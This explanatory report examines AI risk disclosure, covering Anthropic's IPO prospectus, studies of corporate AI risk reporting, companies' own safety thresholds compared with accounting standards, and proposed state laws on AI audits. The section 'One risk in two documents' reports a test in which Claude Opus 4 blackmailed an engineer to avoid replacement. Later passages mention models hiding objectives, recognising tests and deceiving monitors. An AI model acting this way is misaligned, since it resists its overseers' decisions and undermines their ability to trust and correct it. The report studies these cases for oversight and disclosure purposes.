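The 17% rise from $83 to $97.17 shows how much more buyers would pay than Anthropic and its banks had asked. It doesn't show that investors thought the end of humanity unlikely, because they had been able to read the warnings for more than three weeks before Anthropic set the price, and both prices already reflected investors' views of them. Researchers could measure how investors reacted to mine-safety notices because the mining companies' shares were already trading when the notices appeared, whereas Anthropic's shares had no stock-market price before 26 October.

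Supply and demand offer a simpler explanation for the first day of trading. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*, the economist Mohamed El-Erian says investors sold other shares to make room for the huge offering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's shares also fell by 13% between the opening and the close, which is unlikely to mean that investors became more afraid of a catastrophe during the day.

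The level of the price is no more informative than its rise. Suppose a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, and ignore its timing. Investors who thought it had a 1% chance of happening would pay $97.17 for shares they expected to be worth $98.15 otherwise. At 10%, the shares would have to be worth $107.97 without a catastrophe, and at 25%, $129.56. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A buyer could accept his upper figure and still think $97.17 a fair price. Analysts' early valuations ranged from $92 to a two-year target of $155. They disagree so much about the ordinary business that the price could reflect a substantial risk of disaster without anyone being able to tell.

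The risk of human extinction gives investors no reason to prefer government bonds to Anthropic shares, because bondholders would be no better off if everyone died. The risk might persuade people to save less, but that would lower the price of every investment, not just Anthropic's shares.

### One risk in two documents

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that models could "resist shutdown" and even use "blackmail" to keep operating, CBS News reports. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, describes a test of this behaviour. Researchers told the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. Even when the emails indicated that the replacement shared its values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

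The researchers had deliberately left the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% rate comes from an extreme test, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the model would blackmail a customer.

The system card shows researchers, customers and officials how one model behaved, in enough detail that they can question the test or run a similar one on the next model. The warning to investors covers all of Anthropic's models, including future ones, and explains why the behaviour could matter to the business, but it gives no rate or estimate of the cost. Neither document estimates the harm to people outside the company, although the system card describes an intended victim.

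The prospectus would still help an investor interpret system cards. If models are getting better at hiding their objectives, a low rate of bad behaviour in a later test could mean either that the model has improved or that it has recognised the test. A careful reader therefore needs both documents and has to work out the connection between them, which neither explains.

### What shareholders can change

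Shareholders who dislike what they read can do little about it by voting. Each Class A share on sale to the public carries one vote, but a single Class F share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most questions. Another special share allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission, to elect four of the seven directors. The co-founders' majority can decide the other three seats, so the co-founders and the trust can together fill the board without any other shareholder's support. Industrial partners such as Nvidia and Microsoft bought Class N shares, which generally carry no votes.

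Diversified shareholders who want a safeguard that lowers Anthropic's own profits would therefore have to persuade the co-founders or the trust. The arrangement also protects managers from shareholders who want less spending on safety. It is uncertain whether the trust would use its power this way. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is there for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the co-founders can overrule it with the employees' support.

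Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. Delaware law lets shareholders in a listed company of this type sue to enforce that duty if they hold at least $2 million of its shares, or about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price. But directors have wide discretion over the balance, so a suit over an ordinary disagreement about safety spending would probably fail.

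Selling the shares may eventually have more effect. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its part of the offering brought in another $79 billion before fees, so a lower share price would not immediately leave it short of money. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, more than four times those two sums combined. Revenue will cover some of this. If Anthropic has to raise the rest from investors, its share price will affect how much of the company it must sell.

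### What other companies disclose

Anthropic's warnings are far more explicit than most. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of American companies mentioning AI among the risks in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) shows a similar rise in British reports, from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

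Few of these disclosures contain much information. Jaworski and Sutton counted a passage as substantive if it explained how a risk could arise and described concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. For example, a company might report spending £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act. Only 4.3% of British reports in 2025 met this standard. Across the whole period, just seven reports disclosed harm that AI had already caused.

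Companies also write more about risks to themselves than about the harm they might cause. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages of 50 companies and found an average of eleven sentences on legal risks and five on risks to society. The 50 included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but the researchers found nothing about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help build weapons or deceive its operators. Large technology companies tended to attribute harm to third parties who misuse AI.

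Besides filing annual reports, American companies must announce certain important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected the 8-K filings that mentioned AI and found that they mostly concerned deals, partnerships and financial results. About two-thirds were positive in tone, and safety rarely came up.

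Companies say little about the worst risks even where no materiality test applies. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched websites and policy documents as well as annual reports. Of the world's 100 largest listed companies, 13 developed general-purpose AI. Eleven of those 13 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety. Across all the risks studied, the researchers found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it.

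| Study | Documents | How the researchers classified them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Over 30,000 US annual reports from more than 7,000 companies, 2020–2024 | Keyword search; two researchers labelled 444 sentences from 50 companies | A sample of 50 can miss rare disclosures |
| Strauss and colleagues | 7,856 US 8-K filings from 1,741 companies, November 2022 to September 2025 | A language model labelled their tone | Tone is a rough guide to whether a filing describes a risk |
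| Jaworski and Sutton | 9,821 UK annual reports from 1,362 companies, 2020 to part of 2026 | A language model, tested against one person's labels for 474 passages | The final test labels took account of the model's own answers |
| Saeri and colleagues | 539 documents from 200 of the largest listed companies worldwide, early 2026 | A language model, with human review of every result | The sample excludes developers that were then unlisted, such as Anthropic and OpenAI |

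### Risks that investors can ignore

Anthropic's prospectus shows that a materiality test does not exclude catastrophic risk. The test can still leave out harm that costs the company little or nothing, even when the harm to victims is large.

Property damage of more than $1 billion can count as a catastrophe under California's law. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, so even paying for all of $1 billion in damage would take less than six days' revenue. But investors would also worry about lawsuits and new laws, and SEC staff have long warned companies against relying on size alone to judge what is material. If nobody could trace the damage to Anthropic's model, though, those lawsuits and laws might never follow.

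A near miss is even easier to leave out of shareholder disclosures. Suppose a model deceives its monitors during internal use, and staff notice before it does any damage. California may require the company to report this even though nobody was hurt. But if the company lost no customers and delayed no products, it could reasonably decide that investors did not need to know.

Other harms are spread thinly over many people. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, compared Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. His article, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), reports that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. His examples of harm include a Polish doctor whose skills declined and a person in the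 Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged.

### Securities filings or a separate statement

Strauss and colleagues propose bringing AI into the existing securities system through a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on the SEC's 2023 item for cyberattacks, and a permanent section on AI in the annual report. A company would have to report an incident if it had a meaningful effect on operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and a sudden loss of access to another company's model. Companies would also track warning signs, such as a jump in harmful outputs, to help decide whether to file.

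The main advantage is that courts, boards and investors already understand these rules, and the SEC can enforce them. The rules would also cover banks, hospitals and other listed companies that use AI without developing it. Strauss and colleagues argue that the cyber rule has made reporting faster and reports easier to compare, but they do not measure whether attacks now do less harm.

When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed, so the new duties would not have applied to either. They therefore proposed making it harder for large companies to stay private. Since a 2012 law, a company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before it must register with the SEC, and a fund that pools many people's money counts as one. Strauss and colleagues would count the fund's investors individually and limit how much a company can raise privately. Anthropic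 has since listed, but the proposal still matters for OpenAI.

Chakravorti thinks documents written for investors will always leave out too much, and proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about costs to others. It would cover, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders would benefit too, because customers may stop paying for productivity gains that disappear once they count the cost of checking.

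The law Chakravorti starts from is narrower than his aim. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects, but the report goes to shareholders, and only shareholders can sue over the underlying duty. This requirement does not apply to Alphabet or Meta, which are not public benefit corporations. Anthropic would also have to decide which harms to count as its own. Several of Chakravorti's examples involve other organisations' systems, and a general-purpose model can contribute to harm in ways its developer never sees.

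The choice between the two proposals depends on the harm. An 8-K would be faster and easier to enforce for a failure that disrupts a company's customers. Only Chakravorti's statement would be likely to mention the slow loss of a doctor's skills. The near miss might appear in neither, because it has not affected the business or harmed anyone outside the company, even though it may be the best available evidence about a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

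## Accounting standards and company-written safety frameworks

Even if every developer published its near misses, readers could compare the totals only if the developers counted the same kinds of events. Accounting standards solve this problem for financial reports by specifying what a company counts, when it counts it and in what unit.

Suppose one airline borrows $1 billion to buy planes and another leases identical planes for most of their working lives. For decades, the first airline reported a debt of $1 billion and the second could report none, although both had promised to pay similar sums. Since 2019, listed American companies have had to record a dollar liability at the start of most leases longer than a year. An investor can now compare the two airlines' obligations without first finding out whether each bought or leased its planes.

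### How an accounting rule becomes binding

The FASB has seven members, who must give up other jobs to serve. When the board takes up a problem, its staff research it, the board publishes a draft, and anyone may comment. The members then revise the draft and can adopt it by a simple majority. The process can be slow. The FASB and the IASB began joint work on leases in 2006 and published two drafts, and the final rule reached airlines' accounts 13 years after the work began.

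The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation, a private non-profit, appoint the members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Accounting firms and companies used to support the board with voluntary contributions. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies have paid a compulsory fee instead, so a company that dislikes a proposal can't withhold its money.

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, traces the authority of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) to the SEC, which has treated the board's standards as authoritative since 1973. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set criteria for this recognition, including keeping standards current, and left the SEC free to set standards itself. The SEC also oversees the FASB's budget. Under SEC rules, accounts that depart from US GAAP are presumed to be misleading,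 so an American company cannot substitute a method it prefers.

The IASB follows a similar procedure but has no regulator of its own to enforce the result. The trustees of the IFRS Foundation appoint the IASB's members, and a board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, monitors the trustees. The IASB's money comes from contributions by the countries that use its standards, from accounting firms and from sales of its publications. An IFRS standard binds companies only where a jurisdiction adopts it. The EU endorses each standard separately, and in 2004 it left out parts of one on financial instruments.

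Companies lobby both boards, sometimes successfully. But a company that reports under a standard has no vote on it.

### Daimler-Benz in 1993

Until 1993, no German company had listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, largely because the SEC required foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. In March 1993, Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, agreed to do so. The SEC's chairman described the terms in *The Listing of Shares of Daimler-Benz in the U.S. Securities Market* (Breeden, 1993). The company would keep publishing its German accounts and add figures under US GAAP, but could omit some details it did not have for earlier years. Breeden called the financial data that investors use to compare companies from dozens of countries "in a sense, the market's language".

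The Independent (1993) reported that Daimler-Benz's first results, for January to June 1993, showed a profit of DM 168 million under German rules and a loss of DM 949 million under American rules. The company's annual report, *Positioning for the future*, shows a full-year profit of DM 615 million under German rules and a loss of DM 1.8 billion under American rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994) gave the full-year loss as $1.08 billion.

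Provisions, the sums a company sets aside for losses it expects, were among the main differences between German law and US GAAP. German law allowed much larger ones. For example, a company that earned DM 1,000 million in a good year could set aside DM 400 million for losses that never came and report a profit of DM 600 million. If it lost DM 200 million the next year, it could release the DM 400 million and report a profit of DM 200 million. Without the provision, it would have reported a profit of DM 1,000 million and then a loss of DM 200 million. The two-year total is DM 800 million either way, but the provision hides the second year's loss.

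Daimler-Benz's German profit also included a one-time gain of DM 2.6 billion before tax from changing several accounting methods to bring them closer to US GAAP. The company listed the gain separately as extraordinary income. A reader who subtracted it, ignoring tax, would have found a loss of about DM 2 billion under German rules as well.

No fixed conversion rate would have predicted these differences. The two sets of rules gave almost the same profit for 1992, DM 1.45 billion and DM 1.4 billion. US GAAP made the company's 1993 results look worse, but it also added DM 5.8 billion to shareholders' equity by removing the excess provisions.

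Daimler-Benz could still explain the gap item by item. If it sold a subsidiary, for example, it recorded the sale when the contract was signed under German rules, but only when the money changed hands under US GAAP. A sale signed in December and paid for in January therefore appeared in different years in the two sets of accounts. Nobody disputed that the sale had happened or what the price was, so an accountant could record the same contract under either rule. Reconciliation works because both sets of rules apply to the same transactions in the same currency.

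### Five danger levels for one kind of risk

AI developers have no equivalent of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Since the American state laws let them choose their own capability thresholds, each company writes its own standard, tests its models against it and announces the result. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which OpenAI itself had defined.

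Biological and chemical weapons are a good subject for comparison because most leading developers' frameworks cover them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July also has two, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares OpenAI's definitions with those of Google DeepMind and others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

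| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not specified in the definition |
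| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new one without human help | Not specified in the definition |
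| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's High level is similar to Anthropic's CB-1, but a model that helped novices to create a known agent without helping them to deploy it would meet only OpenAI's definition. At the upper level, a model that could by itself synthesise a known, regulated pathogen using connected laboratory equipment would be Critical for OpenAI but would not reach Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Only Google DeepMind's level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

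Companies can use the same word for different levels of capability. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called High, but a model can reach Microsoft's by giving an expert meaningful help with a new weapon, and OpenAI's closest equivalent to that level is Critical. A reader who saw "High" in both companies' reports might conclude that the two models were equally dangerous, when Microsoft had described a much more serious capability.

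Reconciling these levels would require a shared starting point. Daimler-Benz had one in the signed contract, so an accountant only had to reclassify a record. A model's result under OpenAI's framework comes from tests that OpenAI chose with its own definition in mind. Finding out whether the same model reaches CB-1 would take another experiment to gather new evidence, including evidence about deployment, and the outcome would be uncertain.

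The levels have no common unit either. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. If every developer reported the share of novices who succeeded at a specified task, with and without the model, readers could see how far apart two results were, though they would still have to decide how much to trust the tests.

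The frameworks are more alike in outline. Of the twelve that METR examined, all described safeguards for released models, eleven covered the security of model weights, nine had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. This similarity helps readers check whether a company has a policy on a subject, but it doesn't show what each policy includes, much as the fact that two companies publish balance sheets doesn't show whether either counts its leases.

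### When the rules change

Accounting standards also help keep a company's reports comparable over time. Under US GAAP, a company that chooses to change an accounting method must justify the new one as preferable and, unless it is impracticable, recalculate the earlier years shown in its report. IFRS has a similar rule.

Suppose a retailer reported a profit of $90 million last year, then changed how it values its inventory and reported $105 million this year. Profit appears to have grown by 17%. Under the new method, last year's profit would have been $100 million, so profit actually grew by 5%.

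Anthropic's policy revision went much further than a change in valuation method. Before February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* paired each capability threshold with required safeguards and had a section on restricting deployment and further scaling. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risks from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the current version, Anthropic calls the goals in its new safety roadmaps public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

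Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. It still commits to following the recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. The rewrite also added regular risk reports, some of which outside experts will review. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's models became safer between 2025 and 2026 now has to compare results under two different policies.

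The threshold for automated AI research shows the difficulty. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the threshold. The July version of the policy sets it at a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that may well be due to automation. A model could do all the entry-level work without meeting either condition. Under the old threshold, Anthropic had to argue in writing that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. It now addresses that danger under a separate heading.

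The weapons thresholds also changed. The 2025 policy's lower level included radiological and nuclear weapons, but CB-1 does not. The upper level used to cover help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources and now covers replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic revised the upper level's wording again in May 2026.

Anthropic documents these changes better than many companies. It publishes a history that dates and explains each version and links to marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, though not for version 3.0. The history does not show what result an older model would have received under a newer threshold, and California's law does not require this.

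The accounting rule applies only partly to safety frameworks. Much of the February rewrite concerned promises about future conduct, which have no earlier value to recalculate. But thresholds produce a result for each model, so a developer that changed one could assess its next model under both the old and the new wording, as companies sometimes do with profits when they adopt a new accounting standard.

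### Scoring the frameworks from outside

The developers share no standard, so outsiders have applied their own. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit. The researchers scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework and their reasons for the score.

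Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the benchmark's difficulty does not fully explain the low scores. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat.

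These percentages measure how much a company has put in writing, not whether it keeps its promises. A framework can earn points for having a commitment even if the commitment is poor. Scoring also takes judgement, although the reasons are published, so others can dispute them. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before its rewrite.

Other comparisons use different criteria. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates companies on 33 indicators in six areas, with many of the indicators covering matters outside the frameworks, and a 2024 proposal by Alaga and colleagues would grade frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. A company's position therefore depends partly on who grades it. None of these scores could be used to convert an OpenAI result into an Anthropic one, because they grade the companies' policies and don't measure what a particular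 model can do.

### Who could write a common standard

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the nearest thing to a standard with legal weight. It requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. The requirement that levels be measurable gives the AI Office grounds to object to vague ones. But each signatory defines its own levels, so two companies could both comply and still be impossible to compare. When the code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

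Under the AI Act, the code is a stopgap until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, would write that standard at the Commission's request. Their joint AI committee has so far focused on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside firms can certify companies against it. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing and treating risk, but the standard doesn't set a level of biological or cyber capability at which the company must reach a particular conclusion.

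In the United States, the natural candidate to set standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that by May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. According to EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do.

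This lets CAISI run the same test on several competitors' unreleased models, which no developer can do. The results could serve as the shared record that a reconciliation needs. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal basis when it signed them. Its announced work on standards has also had a different focus. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes an initiative to make AI agents (models that carry out tasks for a user) secure and able to work together.

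The federal government has one threshold that would apply to every participating developer, a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. An executive order of June 2026 told national security officials to create it. If a model meets the benchmark, the government can ask to see the model for up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy may keep attackers from learning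 what the government tests for, but it also stops investors and foreign regulators from using the standards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has the technical knowledge to write standards for safety frameworks, and it has published an analysis of what its members' frameworks have in common. However, its members fund it and would have to follow any standards it wrote. The Financial Accounting Standards Board would be in a similar position if it still depended on donations and its donors sat on the board.

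Of these candidates, CAISI comes closest to common measurement and the EU code to a common legal duty. As of late 2026, none had published a threshold that all the major developers must use. Such a threshold would be fairly easy to introduce under existing law, because California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Anthropic, itself a developer, argues that outside bodies should judge developers' safety arguments and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence.

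### How early to set a standard

American securities law operated without the FASB for almost forty years, so it is not unusual that AI has no standard-setter in its first years of mandatory reporting. In 1938, the SEC announced that it would presume accounts were misleading if their methods lacked "substantial authoritative support", and left accountants to supply that support. A committee of accountants issued 51 bulletins over the next two decades. The Accounting Principles Board replaced it in 1959 and issued 31 opinions before the FASB took over in 1973.

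The early bodies that set US accounting standards were part-time and often weak. When Congress created a tax credit for business investment in 1962, the Accounting Principles Board decided that companies should spread the benefit over the life of the equipment rather than record it all in the first year. Large accounting firms objected, the SEC accepted either method, and in 1964 the board did too. Two companies with the same credit could then report different profits.

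This history is good evidence that AI reporting can be useful before it has a complete standard. It is weaker support for letting the reporting companies write the standards. Businesses in 1933 already used double-entry bookkeeping and measured everything in dollars, and AI developers have no equivalent of either. Within five years of the Securities Act, the SEC was also looking to accounting methods that had support beyond the reporting company.

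Others worry that a standard could come too soon. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's experience supports this concern. Its first policy, in 2023, named placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy and required tests every three months. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the tasks with ones it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as forbidding this without an amendment. It had also finished a round of tests three days late to improve their quality, and it extended the interval to six months. If a statute had fixed the original tasks and dates, the company might have had to break the law to improve its tests.

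A standard-setter can revise its rules, as the FASB is expected to do under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but perhaps not quickly enough to keep up with AI. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years. If an AI standard took as long to develop as the FASB's lease rule, it could arrive a decade after the models it was written for.

The choice is easier if lawmakers separate the parts of a framework that are likely to change from those that are not. The SaferAI scores suggest where to start. The best practices that Stelling and colleagues found would earn 75% for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. These scores suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries, while some methods of risk analysis do not exist yet.

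An early standard could let developers choose their own tests but specify how they describe the results. For a biological threshold, each developer would state whose abilities it measured, on which tasks, which tools it compared the model with, and how many people succeeded. A developer that changed a threshold would report its next model's results under both the old and new versions. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 would still not be equivalent, but readers could see whether a difference in results came from the models, the people tested or the definitions.

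## Independent audit in finance and in AI

Even if every developer described its tests the same way, readers would still have to take its word that it ran them properly and left nothing out. Investors have the same problem with company accounts, and since 1933 federal law has required an outside accountant to check the accounts in a prospectus. No American law yet in force requires an outsider to check a frontier developer's safety reports. California's and New York's laws require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a "self-described policy commitment" rather than a duty to undergo an audit.

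Three state laws passed in 2026 begin to create a profession of AI auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to have an annual audit from 2028. California's SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Both California bills became law on 9 September. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so it does not legally require the companies to adopt these measures.

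### Licences and independence

An American accountant needs a state licence, which takes a degree, an exam and supervised work.

AI auditors do not need a licence in 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must submit its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and the procedures it follows. It must staff its audits with competent people, but it does not have to pass an exam to register.

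Under California's SB 813, an organisation that wants the state's designation must show its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, but it has no deadline for designating anyone. Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. Illinois' audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. Its auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but the act creates no body to decide who qualifies.

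Independence rules are much stricter in finance. The SEC's general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. People working on an audit may not own any shares in the client. The audit firm may not keep the client's books or design its accounting systems, because it would then be checking its own work. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, and members of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and approves its fee, so the executives who prepared the accounts do not choose the auditor.

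| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | Main independence rules | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of listed American companies | Yes, every year | No shares in the client; no checking one's own work; a new lead partner every five years | The company, under independent directors; the fee may not depend on the result |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the report must disclose conflicts | The developer; payment may not depend on the result |
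| California SB 813 | No | No operational or management dependence on the company; procedures for managing conflicts | The company may pay market rates; payment may not depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No interest likely to impair judgment; no checking one's own work | The company may pay reasonable compensation |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | None that a court could enforce | No enforceable rule |

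The three state laws therefore let the audited company pay its auditor, as in finance, but none requires independent directors to choose the auditor. The Illinois law does not define "financial interest", which clearly covers shares but may not cover a large consulting contract. A firm that had helped write a developer's safety framework could argue that Illinois law allows it to audit compliance with that framework. AB 1405 would forbid such an audit.

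California also relaxed AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred this for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as it ends. Anyone who was responsible for a matter at a developer must still wait 12 months before auditing it. Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules if they follow their own profession's code.

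### Access and sampling

A financial auditor can ask for any record it needs, and company officers break the law if they mislead it. But its main power is that it can refuse to give an opinion, because the SEC generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor could not get enough evidence to support an opinion.

Illinois gives AI auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The clause does not expressly mention interviewing staff or running the model. To protect its secrets, the developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies.

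These restrictions could make the audit hard to check later. Auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years, including the record of what they examined and why they reached their conclusions. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep supporting documents for ten years, but an auditor cannot keep documents it was not allowed to copy.

Auditors can't examine every transaction at a large company, so they take samples. Suppose customers owe a company $200 million and the auditor wants to detect an overstatement of $6 million. The auditor lists the invoices in order and selects the invoice that contains every two-millionth dollar, making 100 selections. This method favours large invoices and always selects any of $2 million or more. The auditor then asks the customers on the selected invoices to confirm what they owe. If $6 million of the total were fictitious,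 each selection would have a 3% chance of landing on it. The chance that all 100 would miss it is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

An AI auditor could apply the same arithmetic to a developer's records. For example, if a framework required a security officer to approve each person's access to model weights, the auditor could pick 100 of the year's grants of access at random and check that each was approved. If 3% of the year's grants lacked approval, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method is harder to apply to a model's behaviour, because nobody has a complete list of the requests the model will receive.

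### What the auditor concludes

The auditor of a company's annual accounts aims for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A review of quarterly accounts gives only limited assurance, because the auditor mostly asks questions and compares figures. The auditor then states that it is not aware of any material changes the accounts need. An investor can tell from the wording of the conclusion how much work the auditor did.

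Illinois's act does not specify a level of assurance. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe its own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed those standards mainly for financial statements. Accountants also have standards for checking compliance with rules, which an accounting firm could adapt. Even so, two firms could do very different amounts of work and both report substantial compliance.

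Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce raised this problem at a hearing on California's AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal. She called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition argued that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give businesses. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which leaves much of Bennett's objection unanswered. A register may still help standards develop, because auditors must disclose which ones they use and customers can compare them.

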